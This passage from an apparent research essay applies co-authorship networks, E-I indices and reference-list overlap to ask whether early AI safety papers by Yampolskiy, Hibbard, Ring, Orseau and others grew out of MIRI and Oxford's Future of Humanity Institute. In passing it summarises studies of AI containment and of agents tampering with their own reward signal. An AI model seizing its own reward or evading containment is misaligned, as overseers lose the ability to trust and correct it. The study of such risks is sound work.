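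If he first visited in 2012, the two Thessaloniki papers have no prior tie, and *Leakproofing the singularity*, which has a 2011 copyright line, probably doesn't either. His other two papers would still have one, because each has a co-author from the institute. The coding of two or three of the eleven papers therefore depends on the date of one visit.

Yampolskiy says he coined "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" in 2010, so the phrase and the fellowship may be only months apart. Their order matters too, but nobody seems to have established which came first.

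Yampolskiy trained outside AI safety. He took his doctorate at the University at Buffalo, where he held a four-year fellowship from the US National Science Foundation and worked at a biometrics centre. A biography at SPIE, the society for optics and photonics, written when he had just over 50 publications, lists behavioural biometrics (recognising people by how they act), digital forensics and pattern recognition among his interests. In 2008 he and a colleague coined the word "artimetrics" for methods of identifying software agents, robots and virtual avatars for security purposes. He and Fox later suggested artimetrics as training for experts who would review AI systems, a clear case of earlier security work being brought into AI safety.

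The AI safety work by Yampolskiy that the article cites all dates from 2011 or later, and the artimetrics paper is the only work of his it cites from before 2010. This is consistent with his having taken up the problem around 2010 with methods he already had. It is weak evidence, because authors don't cite everything they have written. Lists of research interests are even weaker evidence. For example, the biography printed with his 2013 interview mentions biometrics, neural networks and games but not AI safety, although the interview was entirely about AI safety.

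His funding also links him mostly to security research. He names as funders the National Science Foundation, the National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security, EA Ventures (a short-lived funder of effective altruism projects) and the Future of Life Institute. He gives no dates, but the Future of Life Institute opened in 2014 and EA Ventures in 2015, so neither could have paid for work presented in 2011. There is no record of money from the Singularity Institute beyond whatever it spent on his visit. In 2013 he was raising money from the public for a book on superintelligence, and the interview on MIRI's website gave the campaign some publicity.

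### Fox, Rabkin and Anissimov

The paper on safety engineering lists Fox as a research associate of the Singularity Institute. The copy on Fox's website also has "The Singularity Institute" printed above the title, which a program could easily take as the affiliation of both authors. But according to MIRI's *November 2012 Newsletter*, the institute reissued many of its existing publications in a new template in 2012. The heading probably comes from that template, so it identifies the institute as the producer of this copy and isn't evidence that Yampolskiy worked there.

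Yampolskiy and Fox thank Brian Rabkin and Michael Anissimov for comments in their acknowledgements. Anissimov was the Singularity Institute's media director in late 2012 and had interviewed Muehlhauser for it in September 2011, so at least one member of its staff read a draft. This adds little to what Fox's affiliation already shows, because Fox may have passed the paper to a colleague, and Anissimov's comments may have been about clarity rather than substance.

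Rabkin's affiliation is unknown. His name does not appear in the institute's newsletters for September, November or December 2012, although the September issue includes thanks to eight of the institute's researchers by name. He could have been a volunteer, a friend of either author or a colleague from another field. The next place to look would be the acknowledgements of other institute papers. The answer would not change the result for this paper, since Fox alone is enough to establish a prior tie, but Rabkin should be recorded as "unidentified" rather than as an outsider.

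The acknowledgements also describe the article as an expanded version of the paper on safety engineering that Yampolskiy gave alone in Thessaloniki, so Fox joined an existing project. If the institute had planned the work and recruited a professor to publish it, one would expect Fox's involvement to come before Yampolskiy's.

However, Yampolskiy and Fox write in their conclusion that the safety of AI at human level and above had started to appear in mainstream AI publications "perhaps because of advocacy by organizations like" the two institutes. They come close to admitting that the mainstream work grew out of the institutes' efforts, although they hedge the claim and one of them belonged to an institute they credit.

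The Singularity Institute wanted such papers. Louie Helm, a staff member, gave a talk in December 2012 entitled "The Mainstream Academic Publishing We Need", in which he planned to call for summaries of "our best ideas in standard academic style" and to offer support to people who wrote them. In September, the institute had reported that its fellows and associates had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming in 2012 than they had published in all previous years combined. It thanked Fox, Dewey and Sotala for their work, but not Yampolskiy. The branch hypothesis therefore fits Fox well but Yampolskiy less well, because the institute apparently did not count Yampolskiy among its fellows and associates in the same year that, by his account, it made him an advisor.

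### A critic who joined and a philosopher who was invited

Hibbard's relation to the Singularity Institute is unusually easy to trace because his personal page lists almost everything he has written, with dates. In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, he dates his first publication on intelligent machines to February 2001, two years before his first critique of the institute. He criticised its guidelines on Friendly AI in May 2003 and its theory of collective volition in December 2005. In May 2006 he complained that the first Singularity Summit needed a speaker who favoured regulating AI without banning it, and a month later he published a reply to Yudkowsky's article on AI risk.

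The list then has nothing about the institute for six years. In May 2012 he published his paper on defining an agent's goals in terms of its learned model of the world, and in July he held a written dialogue with Muehlhauser about the dangers of AI. His two papers for that year's conference on artificial general intelligence followed in September. In December the Singularity Institute gave one of them, "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", a $1,000 prize for the best paper on designing safe AI, and made him a research associate. He and Muehlhauser published an article together in 2014.

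A tie counts only if it began before the paper, so Hibbard's work of May 2012 has no formal link to either institute. The September papers are less clear, since the dialogue came first. The institute also announced its prize before the December conference, and Hibbard may have known about it when he was writing. The paper he gave at the 2014 conference does have a prior tie, because he had joined the institute 20 months earlier. The same author can therefore have papers with and without a prior tie, which is a good reason to code papers rather than people.

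Chalmers had less to do with the institute, but it was involved earlier. In the opening note to his 2010 article, he writes that an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York spurred him to think further about the subject. He adds that he had been interested in these ideas since he was a student and first heard explicitly of the "singularity" in 1997. He thanks Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar, among others, for comments. The Singularity Institute later described Shulman as one of its researchers and Vassar as its past president.

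The Singularity Institute gave Chalmers the occasion for the article, and people from its circle commented on it, but his interest was older. The known links are an event and an acknowledgement, both before publication, with no known post or grant. If his 2009 talk counts as the first public version, the article just misses the 2010 starting date for inclusion. Treating the talk as a separate, earlier work avoids this problem, and the invitation preceded both the talk and the article.

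*Leakproofing the singularity* takes its problem from Chalmers's article, so it would be linked to the Singularity Summit through Chalmers even if Yampolskiy had never visited Berkeley. Indirect links like this belong in a separate column, because in a small field almost everyone is connected to everyone else by two or three steps.

### The other authors

The table below applies the same grades to nine more authors. "First paper" means the author's first eligible paper on the subject, which may not be one of the eleven.

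| Author | Links to the institutes | Before the first paper? | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit (event); comments from Shulman and Vassar (thanks) | Yes | Whether he received a fee |
| Omohundro | Talk at Singularity Summit Australia, 2011 (event); keynote at a Future of Humanity Institute conference, 2012 (event); MIRI advisor (advisory role) | Yes, for the 2011 talk | Start of the advisory role; who organised the Australian summit |
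| Goertzel | Director of research at the Singularity Institute (employment) | Apparently | Exact dates of the post |
| Hibbard | Research associate (fellowship) and prize (event), both December 2012 | No | When he learned of the prize |
| Orseau | None found | No known tie | Informal contact; people thanked |
| Ring | None found | No known tie | Informal contact; people thanked |
| Hutter | None found | No known tie | Informal contact; invitations |
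| Dewey | Singularity Institute research associate (fellowship); Future of Humanity Institute research fellow by November 2012 (employment) | Unclear | Start of the associateship |
| Sotala | Singularity Institute research fellow from 2012 (employment) | Yes | When he left |

Omohundro, an AI researcher known for a 2008 paper on the drives that advanced AI systems would tend to have, published an eligible article in 2014. His *Singularity Summit Australia Talk* (2011) links to an event page whose address contains the Singularity Institute's abbreviation, but that doesn't show whether the institute ran the event or lent its name. A recent MIRI team page lists him as an advisor but gives no start date.

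Goertzel, a researcher in artificial general intelligence, held a senior research post at the Singularity Institute in the late 2000s, before he proposed an "AI nanny" in 2011. A dated staff page would still be worth finding to confirm when he worked there. Yampolskiy calls him "a frequent critic of Friendly AI", so the institute employed a researcher who doubted its central idea.

Hutter developed a well-known mathematical model of an ideal agent. The only evidence linking him to the Singularity Institute comes from the institute's side. Its *Research Areas* (2011) cites his work as important to its own programme, which shows that people there had read Hutter but not that they had met him.

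The most important gap in the table is Dewey's affiliation in 2011. The institute called him a research associate when it featured his 2011 paper in November 2012, but it did not say when he had become one. If he was already an associate in 2011, the paper came from inside the institute's circle. By November 2012 he also had an Oxford fellowship. The dates fit the post that Sandberg advertised in January 2012, but the advertisement does not show who got the job.

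With Yampolskiy and Fox, this makes eleven authors. If only employment counts, two of them (18%) had a tie before their first paper. Adding fellowships raises this to four (36%), or five (45%) if Dewey's associateship came before his first paper. Counting every kind of link gives six or seven (55% or 64%). These figures accept Yampolskiy's own date of 2010. Including Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, who all worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, raises the three shares to 36%, 50–57% and 64–71%. The share therefore depends heavily on which links and authors count, and accurate figures could be used to argue either that the literature was independent or that it was not.

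Prior ties show a clearer pattern by subject than in total. At most one of the five researchers who wrote about mathematical models of agents (Orseau, Ring, Hutter, Hibbard and Dewey) had a known prior tie, while all six of the others did. If ties were unrelated to subject, a split this uneven would occur about 1.5% of the time by Fisher's exact test. This supports the earlier suggestion that the mathematical papers might be a separate strand and Yampolskiy's a bridge.

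The result is fragile, however. The records for Orseau and Ring are the thinnest, and if both turned out to have had earlier contact, the figure would rise to about 18%. They also wrote their two 2011 papers together, so they are hardly independent cases.

### Contact and influence

The main objection to this evidence is that a short fellowship shows contact but not influence. A visitor could spend a few weeks in Berkeley, disagree with the researchers there and then write the paper they had already planned. This is plausible because the institute set a low bar for visiting fellows and gave positions to critics such as Hibbard and Goertzel.

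The causation may even run in the other direction. In 2011 MIRI described itself as the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and as the centre of a large network of people interested in them. It was also recruiting, and in July 2012 it reported that it had taken on several more research associates and about a dozen remote researchers since August 2011 (MIRI, 2012). A computer scientist who had started to worry about superintelligence on his own would probably have come across the institute sooner or later, in which case his interest would have led to his visit.

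This is a good objection to the claim that the Singularity Institute produced Yampolskiy's papers. It is a much weaker argument that he worked fully independently, because after a visit we can no longer assume that he reached his conclusions without talking to anyone there. If the 2010 date is correct, his 2011 papers should count for less than a warning from somebody with no contact with the institute, but for more than a repetition of its views.

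Better evidence of influence would have to come from before and during the visit. A talk abstract, grant proposal or lecture from 2008 or 2009 in which Yampolskiy discussed superintelligence would show that his interest predated the visit. His first email to the visiting fellows programme might too, if anyone has kept it. Drafts of the Thessaloniki papers with comments from institute staff would be evidence of influence, especially if the argument changed in response. Asking him could also help, although he has a personal stake in who had the ideas first and would be recalling events from more than 15 years ago.

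In principle, the best test would be to compare the people who visited in 2010 with similar people who applied but did not go. If the visitors went on to publish about AI risk much more often, the visits probably made a difference. The groups would be small, and the institute may have had good reasons for choosing the people it did, so only a large gap would mean much.

Hibbard's case shows that influence doesn't require an affiliation either. He read and responded to the Singularity Institute's work for nine years before he had any formal tie to it. A test based only on positions and fellowships would class his May 2012 paper as independent, although probably few people outside the institute knew its ideas better.

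## Building the co-authorship network

Writing a paper together takes more contact than a short fellowship or an acknowledgement, and the title page gives a date. In a co-authorship network, each author is a point, and a tie joins two authors who wrote a paper together. The separate-strand hypothesis predicts few ties to institute authors, the branch hypothesis predicts mostly ties to institute authors, and the bridge hypothesis predicts a mixture.

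### From a list of papers to a graph

The first step is to decide which names belong to the same person. In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, Newman built each of his networks of physicists, biomedical researchers and computer scientists twice, once matching names on surname and first initial, which merges some different people, and once on surname and all initials, which counts some people more than once. The true number of authors lies between the two counts, which for the biomedical database MEDLINE were about 1.09 million and 1.52 million.

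With a few dozen papers, somebody can check each name by hand, and needs to, because MIRI's publication list gives only initials. A. Salamon and P. Salamon, for example, are both co-authors of one 2010 paper on it. Papers can also appear twice. "Racing to the Precipice", a model of competition between AI developers by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, is on MIRI's list as a 2015 journal article and in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* as a 2013 technical report. Simply adding the two lists would count each of its co-authorship ties twice.

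Next come the weights. Two people who wrote a paper alone probably worked more closely than two members of a large team, and repeated collaboration should count for more than a single paper. Newman therefore gives each pair of authors a weight of 1/(*n* − 1) for every joint paper, where *n* is the number of authors, and adds these up:

weight of a tie = sum of 1/(*n* − 1) over all papers the two wrote together

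Yampolskiy and Fox wrote two papers as a pair, so their tie has a weight of 2. Armstrong and Bostrom also wrote two papers together, but each had a third author, so their tie has a weight of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Under this rule, an author's weights add up to the number of joint papers they wrote. *What holds AI safety together?* credits Newman with a different formula, 1/√(*n* − 1). With that formula, a four-author paper gives each author a total weight of about 1.7, so people in large teams still gain an advantage.

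Solo papers add no ties to the graph. Newman mentions the mathematician Lucien Godeaux, who wrote 643 of his 644 papers alone and has no chain of co-authors leading to Paul Erdős, the usual reference point for such chains. At least four of Yampolskiy's papers from the period add no ties for the same reason: his two Thessaloniki papers, *Leakproofing the singularity*, and *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, which is about machines that tamper with their own measure of success. Authors with only solo papers should stay in the graph as isolated points, because deleting them would remove Chalmers, among others.

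To find a connected component, we start with any author, mark their co-authors, then mark their co-authors' co-authors, and continue until no new names turn up. Everyone marked belongs to the same component. The number of rounds needed to reach someone is the length of the shortest path to them, so Yampolskiy is one step from the Singularity Institute, through Fox or Sotala.

### Who is connected to whom

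The graph below has 20 authors and 15 joint papers, taken mostly from MIRI's list. It leaves out working papers published only by an institute itself, joint papers on other subjects, and Goertzel, whose many collaborations would need a separate search. A complete corpus would add authors, so the numbers illustrate the method and are not final.

| Authors | Joint papers within the group | Connection to the rest |
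|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom, Sandberg (Oxford) | "Thinking Inside the Box" | Four papers with Singularity Institute authors |
| Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Helm, Shulman, Hibbard, Soares, Fallenstein (Singularity Institute) | Muehlhauser with Helm, Muehlhauser with Hibbard, Soares with Fallenstein | The same four papers, and one by Shulman with Fox |
| Yampolskiy, Fox, Sotala, Majot | Yampolskiy with Fox (two), with Sotala and with Majot | Fox's 2010 paper with Shulman |
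| Orseau, Ring | Two papers of 2011 | None |
| Chalmers, Dewey, Hutter, Omohundro | None | None |

The first three groups form one component of 14 authors, 70% of the total. The four papers co-written across the institutes are "Racing to the Precipice", Bostrom and Yudkowsky's handbook chapter, Muehlhauser and Bostrom's "Why We Need Friendly AI", and "Corrigibility", which Armstrong wrote with Yudkowsky and the MIRI researchers Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein.

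Yampolskiy is three steps from Oxford, by way of Fox and then Shulman. That route depends on a single paper, Fox and Shulman's "Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence", whose place in the corpus is debatable because a strict reader could say it is about whether advanced AI would be kind, not about how to prevent harm. Without it, Yampolskiy, Fox, Sotala and Majot form a separate component. Fox and Sotala both held positions at the Singularity Institute, however, so this gap in co-authorship would not by itself show a separate strand.

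A looser rule on subject matter would put Yampolskiy two steps from Oxford, because it would include Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper on how well people predict AI. Counting the early draft of the survey, which listed Muehlhauser as third author, has the same effect, since Muehlhauser also wrote with Bostrom. Because path lengths depend so much on which papers are counted, they can show that people were near each other, but a difference between two steps and three means very little.

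When Yampolskiy spoke in Thessaloniki in October 2011, he had none of these ties. His first joint papers with Fox followed in 2012, and "Racing to the Precipice" completed his path to Oxford in the network only in 2013. The co-authorship record therefore shows him joining the institute's circle as a co-author after he had presented his first papers on AI safety, and does not support the idea that institute colleagues brought him to the subject.

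Orseau and Ring have no co-authorship path to either institute. Orseau co-edited the proceedings of a 2014 conference, which included Fallenstein and Soares (2014), *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, so he was in contact with people who published the institute's work. The network leaves out editorial links because editing a volume isn't co-authorship, and including them would connect almost everyone who attended the same conferences.

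### The E-I index and Yampolskiy's score

The E-I index, which David Krackhardt and Robert Stern introduced in 1988, measures how far a group keeps to itself. *E* is the number of external ties, which join people in different groups, and *I* is the number of internal ties:

E-I index = (*E* − *I*) / (*E* + *I*)

The E-I index runs from −1, when all ties are internal, to +1, when all are external. It can be calculated for a whole network, a group or one person. Here one group is people with a post or fellowship at either institute, and the other is everyone else.

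One disputed date on a profile page can move Yampolskiy's score from one end of the scale to the other. His best-known joint papers on the subject are the two with Fox and the one with Sotala. If he counts as an outsider, both co-authors are external and he scores (2 − 0)/2 = +1. If his visiting fellowship makes him an insider, both are internal and he scores (0 − 2)/2 = −1.

There is at least one more joint paper, *AI safety engineering through introduction of self-reference into felicific calculus* (Majot and Yampolskiy, 2014), which proposes a utilitarian ethical system for AI agents, with artificial pain and pleasure. Both authors give Louisville as their affiliation. Despite its title, the paper could equally belong to the machine ethics comparison group, but including it makes both scores less pronounced.

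| Coding | External ties | Internal ties | E-I index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy outside, without Majot | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| Yampolskiy inside, without Majot | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Yampolskiy outside, with Majot | 2 | 1 | +0.33 |
| Yampolskiy inside, with Majot | 1 | 2 | −0.33 |
| Only paid posts count, with Majot | 1 | 2 | −0.33 |

The last two rows have the same score for opposite reasons. In the fourth row, Yampolskiy is an insider who wrote mostly with insiders. In the fifth, Fox's unpaid associateship no longer counts, so Yampolskiy is an outsider who wrote mostly with outsiders. Counting papers instead of people changes the scores that include Majot from ±0.33 to ±0.5, because Fox then counts twice.

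Changing an author's own label swaps *E* and *I*, which reverses the sign without changing the size. A more useful figure is the share of Yampolskiy's co-authors who held positions at the institutes, which is two out of three whichever label he gets. That fits the bridge hypothesis better than the separate-strand one, although three people are hardly enough to establish a pattern.

Yampolskiy's label matters much less for the whole graph. Hibbard counts as an insider here because he was a research associate by the time of his 2014 paper with Muehlhauser. Dewey also counts as one, although the start date of his associateship is unknown. If Yampolskiy is an outsider, two of the 20 ties are external and the index is (2 − 18)/20 = −0.80. If he is an insider, only his tie to Majot is external and the index is −0.90. Newman's weights change these figures to −0.65 and −0.88. The first changes more,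 mainly because the weights count Yampolskiy's tie to Fox twice.

A network's overall index can mask large differences between groups, so a strongly negative score is weaker evidence of separation than it looks. *Krackhardt's EI-index*, a software tutorial, analyses a network of three offices that scores −0.55 overall. The largest office scores −0.71 and the smallest, with four members, scores +0.62. Members of small groups have fewer colleagues to write with, so their ties tend to be with people outside the group.

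In the 2010–2014 graph, it helps to compare the ties that exist with those that could exist, again treating Yampolskiy as an outsider:

| Pairs of authors | Possible ties | Actual ties | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inside the institutes | 78 | 16 | 21% |
| One inside, one outside | 91 | 2 | 2% |
| Both outside | 21 | 2 | 10% |

People at the institutes often wrote together and rarely wrote with anyone else. The outsiders had only two co-authorship ties among themselves, one between Orseau and Ring and one between two people at Louisville. There is no sign of Yampolskiy writing with Chalmers, or of Hutter writing with Omohundro on this subject. The outsiders therefore look like scattered individuals. This is compatible with several people having reached the problem on their own, but not with an organised rival school.

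The same method can test whether it was reasonable to treat the two institutes as one group. Seven of the 16 ties among insiders (44%) join Oxford to the Singularity Institute, compared with about 41% if the 12 insiders who have ties were paired at random. The ties show no boundary between the institutes, though three of the seven come from "Corrigibility" alone.

### Checking the result against chance

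The index needs a baseline because group sizes alone can make it high or low. *Introduction to social network methods*, an online textbook, gives an example with three types of organisation that exchange information through 14 internal and 50 external ties. Their score is +0.56, compared with +0.47 under random mixing. Chance would produce a difference at least this large about 20% of the time, so the high score is not strong evidence of openness.

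The textbook also rescales the score to the range that the group sizes allow, gets −0.17, and interprets this as a modest tendency to stay within groups. That reading seems doubtful, since such a tendency would put the observed score below the chance level, and it was slightly above. The middle of the possible range is not necessarily what chance would produce.

A permutation test supplies the baseline directly:

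1. Keep the graph as it is, with all its papers and ties.
2. Take the 13 "inside" labels and seven "outside" labels off the authors and deal them out again at random.
3. Count the external ties under the new labels.
4. Repeat many times, and find how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one.

There are only 77,520 ways to assign the labels to 20 authors, so one can count them all instead of sampling. A random assignment produces 9.6 external ties on average, and only 169 assignments (about 0.2%) produce two or fewer. With Yampolskiy as an insider, there are 38,760 possible assignments, and 40 of them (0.1%) produce no more than the one external tie observed.

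The textbook's software instead holds the groups and the number of ties constant and places the ties at random, in 5,000 trials by default. That treats every tie as a separate event, but "Corrigibility" created six at once. Shuffling the labels is the better choice here because it keeps each paper's ties together.

A small probability rules out only the possibility that authors chose co-authors without regard to the institutes. That was already unlikely, since colleagues at almost any organisation write together more than strangers do. Running the same test on a machine ethics research group would give a fairer baseline.

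The result is also more fragile than the probabilities suggest, because under this coding both co-authorship ties between insiders and outsiders involve Yampolskiy. Without him, the index falls to −1.

### Two studies of the later field

Roytburg and Miller applied this kind of analysis to a much larger literature. They began with 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and selected those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model then checked the matches, leaving 6,442 papers. Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its matched keywords that came from the safety list, and scored authors from their papers in the same way.

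The headline result, that 83.1% of ties stay within safety or within ethics, corresponds to an E-I index of −0.66. The reported figures for each side are 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. These three percentages are consistent if, out of every 100 ties, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 join a safety author to an ethics author. That accounts for all 100 ties and leaves none for authors with a mixed record, who made up 51% of the network. The calculation seems to have either dropped their ties or assigned the mixed authors to one side. Dropping the ties would exclude many of the people most likely to connect the two fields.

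Roytburg and Miller also measured how much the connections between safety and ethics depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups. The figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from a few very prolific collaborators and not from the divide itself. The evidence on distance is clearer, with 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs able to reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

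*What holds AI safety together?* found a more connected network in 200 papers dated 2015–2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Over 95% of the authors belonged to one component. Fewer than 10% had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness, a measure of how many of the network's shortest paths run through a person. Institutions of the same type were only slightly more likely to work together than expected by chance (a score of 0.087, where zero means no preference).

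Part of this unity comes from the choice of papers. The students who ran the study started with landmark papers and used reading lists to collect what practitioners regard as the canon, and people whose work forms a canon are likely to know each other's work. The papers also have about nine distinct authors each, and one nine-author paper creates 36 ties, more than all 15 joint papers of 2010–2014 combined. In reply to comments, the students recognised that fellows might list their university instead of the programme where they did the work. Yampolskiy's affiliation line poses the same problem.

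Some of these methods work well on a few dozen papers: components, shortest paths, label shuffling and removing one author at a time. A dataset this small is also easier to check by hand. Focusing on people with several affiliations is still useful, since Fox, Sotala and Yampolskiy matter most to the early graph.

Other methods do not transfer to this network. With only 20 authors, the top 1% would be less than one person. Keyword scores can't separate the institutes from everyone else because both groups wrote about the same subject, so the labels have to come from affiliations. Dropping everyone with a single paper would remove Majot and move Yampolskiy's score as an outsider from +0.33 back to +1. Roytburg and Miller's second test rewires the ties at random while keeping each author's number of ties the same. It is also awkward here because it can produce graphs that no set of papers with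 these numbers of authors could have created.

A network of papers, with a link between any two that share an author, would connect solo work only through its author's other papers. *Leakproofing the singularity* would be linked to the survey Yampolskiy wrote with Sotala, but the link would not show whether anyone at an institute had helped with the earlier paper. Yampolskiy's eight papers would also produce 28 links among themselves, so the most prolific author would dominate the graph even more than he already does.

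## Comparing reference lists

The co-authorship network can't show what an author read before writing a paper alone, and Yampolskiy wrote both of his Thessaloniki papers alone. Reference lists are more useful because solo papers have them too. They can be used to measure the share of a paper's references that come from the two institutes, and bibliographic coupling, which is the number of references that two papers have in common.

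### The share from the institutes

The first count is a simple fraction:

institute share = references with at least one institute author / all references

It is difficult to decide who counts as an institute author, as two of the papers show. Yampolskiy's *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* has 75 references, and Yampolskiy and Fox's paper on safety engineering has 89. The second list comes from the Singularity Institute's edition, which "contains minor changes" according to a note on its first page, so a count from the journal version could differ slightly.

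Under a strict rule, a reference counts if its authors include Bostrom or one of eight people from the Singularity Institute: Fox, Helm, Muehlhauser, Salamon, Shulman, Sotala, Vassar and Yudkowsky. The Singularity Paradox paper has 14 such references: seven by Yudkowsky alone, three by Bostrom (one of them with Yudkowsky), three by Shulman (one with Fox) and one by Sotala. The safety engineering paper has 18.

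A broad rule adds Armstrong, Goertzel, Hanson and Omohundro, who had looser or later ties.

| Coding rule | Singularity Paradox paper | Safety engineering paper |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 14 of 75 (19%) | 18 of 89 (20%) |
| Strict, leaving out works by the paper's own authors | 14 of 72 (19%) | 15 of 78 (19%) |
| Broad | 24 of 75 (32%) | 21 of 89 (24%) |
| Broad, plus Hibbard | 28 of 75 (37%) | 21 of 89 (24%) |

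Each of the added names is open to argument. Goertzel accounts for five of the ten extra works in the first list, and he held a senior post at the Singularity Institute, but four of the five date from 2006 or earlier, probably before he took it. Armstrong's essay is from 2007, and no source gives him a post at Oxford that early. Hanson's tie is clearer, since *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) lists him as a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute. Requiring a tie at the time of the cited work would also reduce the strict count to 13 (17%), because Sotala's paper is from 2009 and his post from 2012.

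The last row shows the error that can come from coding authors by their latest known affiliation. Hibbard's later paper, *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, lists MIRI as one of his two affiliations. Coding him as an institute author would add four works to the Singularity Paradox count, although two of them have titles that begin "Critique of the SIAI", using the institute's old initials.

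The choice of rule also changes the apparent trend. Under the strict rule, the institutes' share stayed the same after Fox joined Yampolskiy. Under the broad rule, it fell by about a quarter. Neither rule shows a rise, so there is no sign that a co-author from the Singularity Institute made the references more dependent on it. Yampolskiy was already citing the institute heavily when he wrote alone. (The printed list of the Singularity Paradox paper includes a 2012 article, so he may have added some references after the talk in October 2011.)

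A fifth of the references is a lot for two small organisations, one of which supplied most of them. Yudkowsky is an author of eight works in the first list, the most of anyone, followed by Goertzel with five. In the second list, Yudkowsky has seven, behind only Yampolskiy. The first list also goes well beyond Yudkowsky's best-known work. Yampolskiy cites his 2008 chapter in an Oxford University Press book, which would have been enough for a writer who needed one respectable source on the dangers of AI. He also cites pages from 2001, 2002, 2004, 2005 and 2007, so he seems to have read widely on the institute's website.

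Even so, about four-fifths of each list comes from elsewhere, including science fiction, robotics, philosophy of mind and computer security. The 20% from the institutes is more than the separate-strand hypothesis predicts. But without the same figure for the institutes' own papers, we cannot tell whether these papers are a branch of the institutes' work or a bridge between it and other fields. The answer also depends on what each citation is used for.

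### Measuring how much two lists overlap

Bibliographic coupling counts the works that appear in both of two reference lists, so nobody has to decide who belonged to an institute. The Singularity Paradox and safety engineering papers share 28 works. Both also cite a 2006 post by Shane Legg about the impossibility of Friendly AI. The website is the same but the titles differ, so this may be a 29th shared work.

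Long lists have more chances to overlap than short ones, so the raw number needs adjusting. If the lists have *A* and *B* entries and *S* in common, the two usual adjustments are:

Jaccard index = *S* / (*A* + *B* − *S*)

cosine = *S* / √(*A* × *B*)

The Jaccard index is the number of shared works divided by the number of different works in the two lists combined. The cosine is a kind of average of two shares, the part of the first list that appears in the second and the part of the second that appears in the first. Both run from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for identical lists. For Yampolskiy's two papers:

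Jaccard index = 28 / (75 + 89 − 28) = 28 / 136 = 0.21

cosine = 28 / √(75 × 89) = 28 / 81.7 = 0.34

Counting Legg's post as the same work would raise these to 0.21 (unchanged after rounding) and 0.35.

The cosine is always at least as high as the Jaccard index, so a cosine from one study is not comparable with a Jaccard index from another. If two lists of 50 works share 20, for example, the Jaccard index is 20 / 80 = 0.25 and the cosine is 20 / 50 = 0.40.

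### An upper reference point

Even two papers that share an author, appeared within about a year of each other and deal with the same problem have a Jaccard index of only 0.21. Authors tend to reuse their files and notes, and often their sentences. Both papers have a passage on Asimov's laws of robotics that cites his original story and the same four papers about the laws, and the two passages share a sentence on why no set of rules can cover every situation.

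The two papers also share other references in groups. Both cite Dennett and Bishop together on whether computers can feel pain. Both also cite further work by Diana Gordon-Spears, who wrote one of the four papers on Asimov's laws, and present it as early research on making software agents behave safely. Together with the four Asimov papers, these two groups account for nine of the 28 shared works. The shared works are therefore not all separate signs of closeness, and the same would be true for any two papers by one author.

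Only three of the 28 shared works are by Yampolskiy, so his citations of his own work are not the main reason for the overlap. Without anything he wrote, the lists have 72 and 80 entries with 25 in common, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.20 and a cosine of 0.33.

Two papers by different authors will normally overlap less than this. A Jaccard index of 0.15 between an institute paper and the Singularity Paradox paper would indicate a very close match, and 0.02 a distant one. But two surveys of the same literature could easily exceed the reference point, even if their authors had never met. The reference point also rests on one pair of papers, and Fox presumably brought some references of his own, which would lower the overlap. The average over every pair of papers in the corpus that share an author would be a better reference point.

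Of the 61 works cited only in the safety engineering paper, 14 come from the institutes by the strict rule. Another 19 are on machine ethics and robot ethics, and Yampolskiy and Fox cite them in their introduction. The later paper therefore added more works from machine ethics, the field it criticises, than from the institutes.

### A formal paper

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau show that an idealised agent built to maximise a reward signal will give itself the highest reward if it can. They cite six works, none from either institute: two by Hutter, two of their own, one by Jürgen Schmidhuber and one by Ray Solomonoff.

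| Pair of papers | Shared works | Jaccard index | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy with Yampolskiy and Fox | 28 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Yampolskiy and Fox with Ring and Orseau | 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Yampolskiy with Ring and Orseau | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The one shared work is Hutter's 2005 book on universal artificial intelligence. Both papers also cite Solomonoff, but the Singularity Paradox paper cites a 1985 article on the social effects of AI, while Ring and Orseau cite a 1978 paper on prediction. A program that matched authors instead of works would record these citations as a link.

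These figures are consistent with the absence of any known affiliation or co-authorship tie between Ring or Orseau and the institutes, but six references are too few to show much. Even if all six had also appeared in the Singularity Paradox paper, the Jaccard index would have been only 6 / 75 = 0.08. Dividing the number of shared works by the length of the shorter list is better for short lists. By that measure, one of Ring and Orseau's six references (17%) appears in the safety engineering paper, compared with 28 of the Singularity Paradox paper's 75 references (37%).

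The absence of institute works from Ring and Orseau's list is no stronger as evidence. If they drew on the institutes as heavily as Yampolskiy did, with a 20% chance that each reference came from them, a list of six would still contain none about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Even at a rate of 39%, a result of zero would not be surprising at the usual 5% level. Adding their other 2011 paper would help a little, but it has the same authors and covers related questions, so it is not independent evidence. A convincing result would need the combined lists of several mathematical papers by different people.

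Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) shows another limitation of coupling. He responds directly to Ring and Orseau with an example of an agent that earns its reward by correctly guessing something it can't see directly. If the agent tampered with its inputs, it would lose the observations it needs and guess worse, so it leaves the inputs alone. He explains that this doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau's results, because their agents' goals are defined only in terms of observations, while his agent's are defined in terms of its history of both observations and actions.

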